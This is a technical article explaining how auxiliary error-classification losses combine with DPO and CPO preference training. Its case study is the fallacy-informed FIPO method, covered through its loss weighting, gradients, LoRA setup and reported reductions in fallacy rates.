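# Auxiliary classification losses in preference optimisation: penalising named types of error in generated text

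## What a preference pair tells a model, and what it leaves out

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. To use an auxiliary classification loss, researchers also label each worse answer with its type of fault, such as a false cause or an unsupported claim. They then add a term to the training objective that is low when the model, or a separate classifier, predicts that label correctly. They hope that a model trained to recognise named faults will commit fewer of them. Whether the label adds any information depends on what the comparison already contains.

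### From imitation to comparison

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer given the prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The products are very small, so practitioners work with their logarithms. An answer with a log-probability of −30 has a probability of roughly one in ten trillion.

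Before training a model on comparisons, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good answers and adjust the model to make them more probable. This teaches the model to imitate good answers but doesn't penalise bad ones. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in machine translation. Strong translation models still occasionally omitted part of a sentence, and so did some of the human translations used as training targets.

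A preference pair supplies the missing push. It consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). In the older way of using such pairs, a separate network called a reward model learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$, on the assumption that the probability of a judge preferring $y_w$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

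The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to its starting point. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only differences in scores matter here, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted preferences. The losses below inherit that property.

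### The DPO and CPO losses

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that maximises reward under a penalty for drifting has a known mathematical form. Solve that form for the reward, and the reward becomes a log-ratio of two policies plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the prompt term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

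$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

with one log-ratio for each answer:

$$\Delta_w = \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x), \qquad \Delta_l = \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy after supervised fine-tuning. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective ties the policy to the reference model. The log-ratio $\Delta_w$ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and $\Delta_l$ measures the same for the dispreferred answer. Their difference, times $\beta$, is the *margin*,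 and a large positive margin gives a small loss.

Gradient descent makes small changes to $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, it raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contributes almost nothing to the update.

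Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), the method of Xu and colleagues, makes two changes. It replaces the reference model with a uniform one that gives every answer the same probability, so the reference terms cancel and the computer need not hold a second model in memory. It also adds a term for the preferred answer on its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_w\big]$$

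where $\ell_w = \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred answer and $\ell_l = \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$ its log-probability for the dispreferred one.

The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. It falls only when those answers become more probable in absolute terms.

### One bit per pair

Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, train on pairs of short arguments in which the worse one contains a fallacy. One of their prompts asks for an argument against tax subsidies for embryonic stem cell research. The preferred answer is that some Christians disagree with such research. The dispreferred answer calls supporters of the subsidies godless and immoral, which is a personal attack. Another bad answer could claim that the subsidies are driving people out of religion because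 church attendance fell after they began, which is a false cause. Pairs that share a prompt and a good answer but contain different fallacies are normal in the data, since the team generated four fallacious arguments for every good one.

The table below shows what DPO gives with $\beta = 0.1$ and made-up but plausible log-probabilities. Cells with an arrow show the reference model's value, then the trained policy's.

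| Pair | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attack, before training | −30 | −34 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Personal attack, after training | −30 → −28 | −34 → −42 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| False cause, after training | −30 → −28 | −39 → −47 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Personal attack, both answers less likely | −30 → −35 | −34 → −49 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

The trained personal-attack pair and the false-cause pair have the same loss and the same gradient weight (about 0.027). The formula's only inputs are four log-probabilities, so it has no term for the type of fault. CPO drops the reference values, but it also gives the two pairs identical losses if the two bad answers have equal probability under the policy.

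The model still learns something about the fault, because the two bad answers consist of different words and the gradient lowers the probability of the particular words in each. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that where two answers share tokens, their contributions to the gradient tend to cancel, so the update is concentrated on the tokens that differ. If a pair differed only in the faulty clause, the update would fall mostly on that clause.

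In real preference pairs, a human-written argument and a machine-written fallacy on the same topic usually differ in length, tone and vocabulary as well as in logic, and all of these differences affect the gradient together. Training therefore has to average over many pairs to isolate the fault. The preference label on each pair records only which answer won, which is one bit of information. A label naming one of 13 fallacies could add up to 3.7 more bits (the base-2 logarithm of 13), all of them about the fault.

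A preference pair also leaves out how serious the fault is. To build their pairs, Xu and colleagues had automatic evaluators score three translations of each sentence, then kept the best and the worst and discarded the middle one. The loss does not use the scores, so a translation with one missing detail counts the same as a ruined one. Lambert notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight, although labels richer than a binary choice exist, and lists variants that address this, for instance by requiring a wider margin for some pairs than for others. These variants account for how much worse an answer was, but still leave out what was wrong with it.

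### When both answers become less likely

In the last row of the table, the preferred answer has become about 148 times less probable than it was at the start, yet the DPO loss is as low as in the rows where things went well. Preferred answers also became less probable when Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, with DPO on 100 pairs of assistant replies. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3. That of the dispreferred answers fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is far more than anyone would use in practice, so the size of the drop is not typical, but Lambert describes a fall in both probabilities as a frequent effect of this family of methods.

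Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, trace the effect to a shortage of constraints, since the loss fixes only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the dispreferred one 0.01, and training with $\beta = 1$ aims at a preference of ten to one. Then any two probabilities in the ratio 20 to 1 are a perfect solution, including both 0.4 and 0.02, and 0.002 and 0.0001. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, add that driving the dispreferred answer's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the preferred one.

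Because probabilities sum to one, any probability that both answers lose must go to other outputs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where it goes by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In error correction, a pair that makes a personal attack less likely contains nothing to stop a false-cause fallacy from becoming more likely.

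Razin and colleagues found the effect strongest where the two answers produce similar hidden states, the vectors of numbers a model computes at each token before it predicts the next one. Pairing an answer with a copy that has one faulty clause would identify the fault most precisely, but such near-identical pairs would probably also be the most likely to lower the probability the model gives the good answer.

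CPO's extra term is one remedy. In the table's numbers, the CPO loss starts at 30.51 and falls to 28.22 when the preferred answer becomes more likely, but rises to 35.22 when both answers become less likely. The term also shifts training back towards imitation. Cho and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, such a term pushes the preferred answer up at least ten times as strongly as the comparison does. CPO as written has that weight, and Mouchel and colleagues run it with that $\beta$. In the refusal experiments, Razin and colleagues got better results by filtering out the overly similar pairs than by adding a term of this kind. It remains unclear how much any of this harms finished models, and Lambert says developers still use DPO and its relatives widely because they are simple to run.

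### Error taxonomies

To label faults, someone first has to decide what kinds there are. An error taxonomy is such a list, with a definition for each type. Mouchel and colleagues use 13 logical fallacies:

- faulty generalisation, false causality, circular reasoning and false dilemma;
- appeal to popularity, appeal to emotion and personal attack (*ad hominem*);
- equivocation, which is the ambiguous use of a key term, and extension, which is an attack on an exaggerated version of the opponent's position;
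- fallacies of relevance, of credibility and of logic, and "intentional" fallacies.

They define false causality as jumping to a causal conclusion without supporting evidence. Their example is a speaker who credits daily vitamins for never having had the flu.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for hallucinations, meaning output that looks credible but is false or unfaithful to the material the model received. Its taxonomy has three levels. The top level separates faithfulness errors, which you can find by reading the prompt and the answer, from factuality errors, which take knowledge of the world to find. Below that are five groups and then 11 types, including baseless information, information omission and fabricated entity. In one example, a model asked to name three pre-trained language models answers BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words, so the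 answer contains a *factual recall error*. Besides the type, the full annotation marks the wrong words and supplies a correction.

An error label carries more information than a preference mark, but it is also noisier, partly because the categories overlap. In the fallacy list, *ad hominem* is an irrelevant attack on the person making the argument, while the fallacy of credibility is an attempt to disprove an argument by attacking the speaker's character. Two annotators would probably struggle to keep them apart. The hallucination types overlap too. Xu and colleagues' larger detector, which has 14 billion parameters, decides whether an answer contains a hallucination with 89.1% accuracy and gets the exact type right (with "no hallucination" as one option) 83.05% of the time. It does far worse on factual recall and factual inference errors, confusing them with each other and often missing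 them altogether. What counts as an error also depends on the task, since baseless information is a fault in a summary but not in a short story.

### What "classification" and "auxiliary" mean here

The term "auxiliary classification loss" can be confusing because DPO is already a classification loss. Rafailov and colleagues present it as one, and Asadi and colleagues work out the correspondence. In DPO, the classifier takes a pair of answers and predicts which one won. The policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, determine the predicted probability of each outcome, and the target is always probability 1 that $y_w$ won. Applying the standard cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, gives exactly the DPO formula. With an auxiliary classification loss, the classifier instead takes a single answer and predicts what type of error,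 if any, it contains.

The word "auxiliary" is just as ambiguous. Asadi and colleagues use "auxiliary information" for numerical ratings of the two answers, which again measure how much better one answer is and can soften the target from certainty to, say, 80%. AuxDPO, introduced in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), does not use error labels despite its name. It addresses DPO's hidden assumption that the policy can represent any pattern of preferences. Because a real network cannot, DPO produces the nearest pattern the network can express, and which pattern is nearest depends on which comparisons are common in the data. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which DPO ends up favouring the second-best one, even though every comparison reflects the true rewards. AuxDPO adds extra adjustable variables to the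 loss to absorb the mismatch.

### Where an error label can enter

A real error label can enter training through the policy, the reward or the preference loss. Fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO), the method of Mouchel and colleagues, attaches a classification head to the policy and adds the head's loss to CPO's. The head is a small layer that takes the policy's hidden state as input and outputs a probability for each fallacy. When the label enters through the reward, a separate classifier or a reward model with a classification term learns the labels, and the policy trains against its output as a score or penalty. Methods such as F-DPO put the label inside the preference loss, where it changes the margin a pair must reach or even which answer counts as preferred. A head's loss acts on the policy's hidden states and affects the probabilities of answers only through shared parameters,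 whereas a penalty or an altered margin acts on those probabilities directly.

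## How a classification loss is joined to a preference loss

FIPO, which Mouchel and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in April 2025, adds the two losses together. The sum is simple enough that one can work out on paper how the extra term affects the policy, and how strongly.

### From debate topics to labelled pairs

The good arguments come from ExplaGraphs, an existing dataset of debate topics. Each entry has a topic, a stance (supporting or counter) and an argument of 5 to 20 words. Mouchel and colleagues used 1,968 entries for training and kept 400 for testing. For every training argument, they had ChatGPT write four fallacious ones on the same topic. The prompt included the name and definition of a type of fallacy, two examples and a 25-word limit. This gave 7,872 preference pairs, each labelled with the fallacy in its bad argument.

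Developers more often sample both answers of a pair from the model they are training. The team avoided this because the model's own output might contain too few examples of the rarer fallacies. They set the mix of fallacy types to match LOGIC, a collection that other researchers gathered from the web. According to *FIPO*, a blog post about the method by co-author Debjit Paul, faulty generalisation makes up 18.0% of the data, personal attack 12.3%, appeal to popularity 9.5%, false causality 8.8% and circular reasoning 7.0%. Seven other types make up between 5.4% and 6.8% each, and equivocation makes up 2.0%.

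The team labelled each bad argument with the type of fallacy they had told ChatGPT to write, so the label is wrong wherever ChatGPT followed the instruction badly. The good arguments all get a fourteenth label, "not a fallacy". This assumes that ExplaGraphs contains no fallacies, which Mouchel and colleagues list as a limitation. One of the good arguments for legalising cannabis is that making marijuana more available is not a bad thing, which comes close to circular reasoning.

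### The head and its loss

During training, the policy processes each argument together with its topic and stance. FIPO takes the last layer's hidden state at the argument's last token, a vector $h$. The policy processes tokens from left to right, so it has processed the whole argument only at that position. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the two 7-billion-parameter models in the experiments, $h$ has 4,096 entries.

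The classification head is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{13} e^{z_j}}.$$

The matrix $W$ has 14 rows, one for each label, and $b$ is a vector of 14 constants. The head gives label $k$ probability $p_k$, where $k=0$ means "not a fallacy" and 1 to 13 are the fallacies. A label gets a high probability when $h$ points in a similar direction to that label's row of $W$. The head has about 57,000 parameters, far fewer than the model it is attached to.

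The loss applies cross-entropy to both arguments in the pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w_0 \log p_0(h_w) + w_k \log p_k(h_l)\Big].$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states for the preferred and the dispreferred argument, and $k$ is the fallacy in the dispreferred one. The weight $w_k$ is that fallacy's share of the dataset, and $w_0$ equals the smallest of the 13 shares. The full objective is then

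$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

The team chose CPO as the base because it gave the best balance of argument quality and fallacy rate among the preference losses they tried, and Paul reports that they chose 0.3 by experiment. The classification term does not depend on CPO, so it could also be added to DPO, or to plain supervised fine-tuning if the data included the fallacious arguments and their labels.

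### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the head gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, whose negative natural logarithm is 2.30. The weighted loss is $0.3 \times 0.18 \times 2.30 = 0.124$ if the argument is a faulty generalisation and $0.3 \times 0.02 \times 2.30 = 0.014$ if it is an equivocation. The second loss is one-ninth of the first, although the predictions are equally bad.

| Correct label | Weight | Cost when the head gives it probability 0.1 | Share of all fallacy weight |
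|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 0.180 | 0.124 | 34% |
| Personal attack | 0.123 | 0.085 | 16% |
| Appeal to popularity | 0.095 | 0.066 | 9% |
| False causality | 0.088 | 0.061 | 8% |
| Circular reasoning | 0.070 | 0.048 | 5% |
| Equivocation | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.4% |
| Not a fallacy | 0.020 | 0.014 | – |

Frequency is included twice in the last column. Faulty generalisations are nine times as common as equivocations, and each one also has nine times the weight, so as a group they have 81 times the total weight in the loss. Engineers with unbalanced data often do the opposite and give rare classes a larger weight, so that the classifier doesn't perform poorly on them. Mouchel and colleagues gave common fallacies more weight because they wanted training to focus on the fallacies that people commit most.

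The weights also bias the head's predictions. If an argument is equally likely to be a "faulty generalisation" or "not a fallacy", an unweighted loss is lowest, on average, when the head gives each label a probability of 0.5. Weights of 0.18 and 0.02 move that minimum to 0.9 for the fallacy and 0.1 for "not a fallacy". The head's output is therefore a biased estimate of how likely an argument is to be fallacious, and anyone reusing it as a fallacy detector would have to correct for the weights first.

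### The gradient on the hidden state

A policy changes only through gradients, so the next step is to differentiate the loss. For one fallacious argument with label $k$, the classification term contributes $-\lambda w_k \log p_k$. Writing out the softmax gives

$$-\log p_k = -z_k + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_j$ gives $p_j$ from the second part, and an extra $-1$ from the first part if $j=k$. Let $e_k$ be the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Since $z = Wh + b$, the chain rule multiplies by $W^\top$, the transpose of $W$:

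$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\big(-\lambda w_k\log p_k\big) = \lambda\, w_k\, W^\top (p - e_k).$$

Gradient descent pushes $h$ in the opposite direction, towards the row of $W$ for the correct label and away from each other row in proportion to the probability that row wrongly received. Suppose that, for a faulty generalisation, the head gives 0.5 to "not a fallacy", 0.1 to "faulty generalisation" and 0.4 to the other types together. The push towards the faulty-generalisation row has size $0.054 \times 0.9 = 0.049$, and the push away from the "not a fallacy" row has size $0.054 \times 0.5 = 0.027$. For an equivocation with the same pattern of probabilities, both pushes are nine times smaller. Once the head gives the correct label a probability near 1, $p - e_k$ is near zero and the pushes almost disappear.

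The factor $W^\top$ makes the gradient on $h$ small at the start of training, because a new head normally begins with small random weights. At first, most of the learning therefore happens in the head. The classification loss gives the policy a consistent gradient only after the rows of $W$ have come to represent the error types.

### Recognising a fallacy and writing one

This gradient does not contain $\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, the policy's probability of writing the fallacious argument, so the term penalises the policy for failing to recognise a fallacy rather than for writing one.

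Two imaginary policies show that labelling fallacies correctly is different from avoiding them. The first commits a fallacy in every argument it generates, but the head can label every training argument correctly from its hidden states, so its classification loss is close to zero. The second never commits a fallacy, but its head gives each of the 14 labels a probability of 1/14. Its classification loss is about 0.30 (0.09 after multiplying by lambda), so the first policy scores better on this term alone.

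A penalty on production would have a different form. Let $c(y)$ be a fixed classifier's probability that a text $y$ contains a fallacy. Then the penalty would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[c(y)\big],$$

an average over texts that the policy itself generates. To lower it with the classifier fixed, the policy has to generate fewer texts that the classifier flags. The average in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}}$ runs over a fixed dataset of arguments by other writers, and the policy can lower it without changing a word of its own output.

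FIPO does contain some pressure against producing fallacies, but it comes from the CPO loss, which has no access to the label.

The fixed dataset also matters because ChatGPT's fallacies don't look much like the policy's. In a typical ChatGPT example of faulty generalisation, someone smokes cannabis and becomes successful, then concludes that everyone who smokes it will. After supervised fine-tuning on ExplaGraphs, Llama-2 wrote "Surrogacies are dangerous for children", which GPT-4, the judge in the experiments, also classed as faulty generalisation. That claim is closer in form to "Urbanization increases pollution", which is labelled "not a fallacy" in the training data. A classification head could therefore become very good at detecting anecdotes followed by "everyone" and still miss the kind of generalisation the policy tends to write.

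Mouchel and colleagues attribute their method's success to a higher loss on misclassified generalisations, which they say helps the model identify them and produce fewer of them. The formula supports the claim about identification, but the claim that the model produces fewer is a hypothesis about how learning to recognise a fallacy affects what the model writes.

### Shared weights and LoRA

The classification term can affect generation only by changing parameters that generation uses. These do not include the classification head. When the trained model writes an argument, it computes next-token probabilities from its hidden states as usual, so deleting the head does not change the output.

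That leaves the model's own layers, and in FIPO most of those are frozen. The team trains with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method for adjusting a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $M$ as it is and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$M' = M + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $M$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, then $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$ and $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$. FIPO sets the rank $r$ to 16 and $\alpha$ to 32, so the correction $BA$ is multiplied by $\alpha/r = 2$. Together, $A$ and $B$ form an adapter with 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $M$. Mouchel and colleagues place adapters in the attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens, and report 8.3 million trained parameters, or 0.12% of the model. They probably adapt two matrices in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, which would give 8.4 million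 parameters.

Both losses train the policy only through these adapters. The gradient on $h$ flows back through the frozen layers and updates the entries of $A$ and $B$. The policy uses these same matrices at every token, both when it processes an argument from the dataset and when it writes its own, and they are the only link between the two activities.

The classification loss affects an argument's wording indirectly. It changes the hidden state at the argument's last token, which determines what the model would write next and has no effect on the words before it. Those words change only because the adapter that changes this hidden state also operates at earlier positions, where it shifts other hidden states as a side effect.

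The side effect may help by making "this is an overgeneralisation" a clearer feature of the hidden states, even partway through a sentence. When CPO makes the bad arguments less likely, it could then lower the probability of continuations that have that feature, instead of the particular words in each example. Alternatively, the adapters may write the label into directions of the hidden state that have almost no influence on the next token, since a vector with 4,096 entries has plenty of room for 14 labels. The head would then classify just as well, and the classification loss would have the same value, but the arguments would not change.

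### How strong the term is

Lambda alone says little about the strength of the term, because the class weights shrink it further. The expected weight of a fallacious argument is the sum of each type's share multiplied by its weight. The weight equals the share, so this is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{13} w_k^2 = 0.18^2 + 0.123^2 + \dots + 0.02^2 \approx 0.095.$$

Each pair also contains a sound argument, with a weight of 0.02. The total weight is 0.115, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives an effective coefficient of about 0.035 per pair. If every weight were 1, the total would be 2 and the coefficient would be 0.6, about 17 times as large.

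The true shares may differ slightly from those in Paul's list. For one ablation, the team cut the dataset down to 194 examples of each fallacy, so the rarest type must have had at least 194 examples, or 2.5% of the data, rather than the listed 2.0%. Picking four different types for each argument would raise the rarest type's share, because no common type could be drawn twice for the same argument. The total hardly changes. With a smallest share of 2.5% and a somewhat more even mix of types, the coefficient would lie between 0.031 and 0.036.

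The classification term's coefficient of 0.035 is similar to the weight of CPO's comparison term in the example below. Before training, the personal-attack pair from the earlier table has log-probabilities of −30 and −34. With $\beta = 0.1$, the comparison term pushes the bad argument's log-probability down with a weight of $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.4) = 0.04$. Both weights are far smaller than the imitation term's weight of 1. This is only a rough guide, because the coefficients multiply different things. An argument's log-probability is a sum over perhaps 20 tokens, while the head makes a single prediction for the whole argument.

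Mouchel and colleagues use Adam, which divides the gradient of each parameter by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. The head's parameters get gradients only from the classification term, so making that term 17 times stronger would barely change their updates. The adapters get gradients from both losses, and the coefficient sets their relative weight. With a coefficient of 0.035, the head can therefore still become a good classifier, but the policy is limited in how much it changes to make classification easier.

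### "Uniform" weights and normalisation

This arithmetic assumes that the loss is computed exactly as in the published formula, but software often computes a weighted loss differently. The README for the code that Mouchel, Paul and colleagues released lists two weighting schemes, "frequency" and "uniform". Uniform weighting applies the same penalty to all fallacy types, and the README recommends frequency weighting because it works better. It doesn't state what the uniform penalty is, or whether the program rescales the weights before using them.

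Both gaps affect the strength of the term. A uniform weight could be 1, or it could be 1/13, so that the weights sum to one as the frequencies do. With a weight of 1/13, the coefficient would be 0.046, only a third more than with frequency weights.

Rescaling could matter even more. The code uses the machine learning library PyTorch, whose standard function for this kind of loss, *CrossEntropyLoss*, returns a weighted mean by default, according to its documentation. When the labels are class numbers, the function multiplies each example's loss by its weight, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights in the batch (the group of examples processed together). The absolute size of the weights cancels, so only their ratios affect the loss. When the labels are probability vectors, the function divides by the number of examples instead, so the weights' absolute size still affects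 the loss.

The table below gives the coefficient, including lambda, under several readings. The two PyTorch rows assume class numbers as labels and large batches.

| How the program computes the term | Sound argument | Fallacious argument (average) | Total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula, frequency weights | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Published formula, all weights 1/13 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
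| Published formula, all weights 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| PyTorch default, both arguments in one call, frequency weights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| PyTorch default, a separate call for each argument type, frequency weights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the program makes separate calls, the low weight on sound arguments has no effect, because every example in their call has the same weight, which cancels. With one pair per batch, the fallacy weights cancel too, so frequency and uniform weighting are equivalent.

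Whether the program follows the published formula or PyTorch's default affects how to interpret one of FIPO's ablations, in which frequency weights did better than what the paper calls unweighted cross-entropy. "Unweighted" normally means that every weight is 1. If the program follows the formula, the unweighted version applies the classification term about 17 times as strongly as the weighted version, so the ablation changes both the emphasis among the fallacies and the overall strength of the penalty. If the program uses PyTorch's default, the total strength is the same in both versions, and the ablation tests only the emphasis.

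## What the fallacy experiments found

Mouchel and colleagues trained models on the same arguments with and without the classification term to test whether it changes what a model writes. They used Llama-2 and Mistral, both open models from 2023, and first fine-tuned each on the good arguments from ExplaGraphs. These baselines are labelled SFT (supervised fine-tuning) below. From each baseline, they trained one version with FIPO and four with other methods: DPO, CPO, PPO and KTO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is reinforcement learning against a reward model, which here was a classifier trained to tell fallacious arguments from sound ones. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) scores answers individually as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

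Every model then wrote arguments on the 400 test topics, and GPT-4 labelled each argument with one of the 13 fallacies or none. Paid annotators who saw GPT-4's labels agreed with 95.5% of them by majority vote, although agreeing with a suggested answer is easier than finding a fallacy unaided.

### The overall fallacy rates

Each percentage point in the table stands for four arguments.

| Method | Llama-2 fallacy rate | Arguments | Mistral fallacy rate | Arguments |
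|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.5% | 138 | 32.5% | 130 |
| DPO | 31% | 124 | 33.75% | 135 |
| CPO | 28% | 112 | 30% | 120 |
| KTO | 27.75% | 111 | 27.75% | 111 |
| PPO | 26% | 104 | 29% | 116 |
| FIPO | 17% | 68 | 19.5% | 78 |

Mouchel and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 17.5%" in their abstract, and Paul repeats the number in his post. It is the fall from 34.5% to 17% on Llama-2, so the unit should be percentage points. The relative reduction is larger, at about half on Llama-2 and 40% on Mistral.

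FIPO's improvement over SFT includes whatever CPO achieves alone. Comparing FIPO with CPO isolates the effect of the classification term, and the gap is 11 points on Llama-2 and 10.5 on Mistral. If the two methods had the same underlying fallacy rate, gaps this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments of this size. The gains from the other methods are much less certain. On Mistral the best of them, KTO, produced 19 fewer fallacies than SFT, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in seven.

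These calculations cover only chance variation in which arguments the models wrote. Training the same method from different random starting points can also give different models, and the paper reports a single figure per method with no measure of that variation. The team also chose CPO as FIPO's base because of its results on these same 400 topics, which probably inflates FIPO's results a little. I don't expect either problem to explain a difference of 11 points on one model and nearly the same on another, but only repeated runs could settle it.

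### Almost all of the reduction is in one fallacy

The breakdown by type makes the result look narrower. The counts below are GPT-4's verdicts for the three most relevant methods.

| Fallacy | Llama-2 SFT | Llama-2 CPO | Llama-2 FIPO | Mistral SFT | Mistral CPO | Mistral FIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 110 | 77 | 28 | 92 | 89 | 38 |
| False causality | 10 | 19 | 14 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
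| Appeal to emotion | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| False dilemma | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Circular reasoning | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All other types | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 138 | 112 | 68 | 130 | 120 | 80 |

(The last column adds up to 80, two more than the published total of 19.5% implies. The discrepancy is too small to matter.)

With FIPO, faulty generalisation on Llama-2 fell from 27.5% of arguments to 7%, a drop of 82 arguments, while all other fallacies together rose from 28 arguments to 40. CPO produced 35 of these other fallacies. If FIPO had reduced them from CPO's level in the same proportion as faulty generalisation, there would have been about 13.

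Mouchel and colleagues attribute this to faulty generalisation having the largest weight in the loss. The explanation fits, but the experiment can barely test it because the models seldom commit the other fallacies. Personal attack has the second-largest weight, yet Llama-2 made no personal attacks after fine-tuning, so there was nothing to reduce. GPT-4 found no examples of four other types (fallacies of logic, credibility and extension, and intentional fallacies) in these models' output, although they make up about 23% of the training labels. The models' mix of fallacies was very different from the web-based mix in the training data, with faulty generalisations making up four out of five of Llama-2's fallacies.

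False causality is the best remaining test because it has a fairly large weight and does occur in the models' output. Across both models, the number of cases fell from 35 with CPO to 30 with FIPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

There is only weak evidence that the model replaced its generalisations with other fallacies. On Llama-2, appeal to emotion and false dilemma each rose from 1% with SFT to 2.5% with FIPO, a change from 4 arguments to 10. If both models were equally prone to false dilemmas, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. On Mistral, false dilemmas didn't increase.

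The rise in appeals to emotion has slightly better support, because it occurred on both models. Together they produced 9 cases with SFT and 22 with FIPO, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. But with nine fallacy types, one such result is not surprising. CPO had already raised the number to 13, so the classification term may not be responsible for the whole increase. Circular reasoning appeared in 7 cases with SFT, none with CPO and 8 with FIPO. CPO may have removed this fallacy and the classification term may have brought it back, but the numbers are again very small.

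Across the two models, FIPO produced 100 fewer faulty generalisations than CPO but 16 more fallacies of other kinds. A shift to other fallacies can therefore explain only a small part of the reduction.

### Better arguments, or only fewer fallacies?

A model could avoid fallacies by writing bland or irrelevant arguments, so the team also measured quality. Human annotators compared arguments from each trained Llama-2 model with the SFT model's arguments on the same topics. Three people judged each pair, choosing the better argument or calling a tie, and the team discarded pairs without a majority verdict.

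| Compared with SFT, human judges | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.3% | 40.3% | 9.4% |
| FIPO | 46% | 23% | 31% |

Against SFT, FIPO won slightly less often than CPO but lost far less often. Excluding ties, FIPO won two-thirds of its comparisons and CPO won 56%. With at most 200 comparisons per method, CPO's lead over SFT could be chance, but FIPO's is too large to be. Nobody judged FIPO's arguments side by side with CPO's, so it is harder to say how those two compare. DPO's win rate, 46.5%, was also about the same as FIPO's.

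Annotators were told to pick the argument that most clearly addressed the topic and stance. These results are therefore evidence that FIPO did not make the arguments worse, but they don't independently confirm that it made them more logical.

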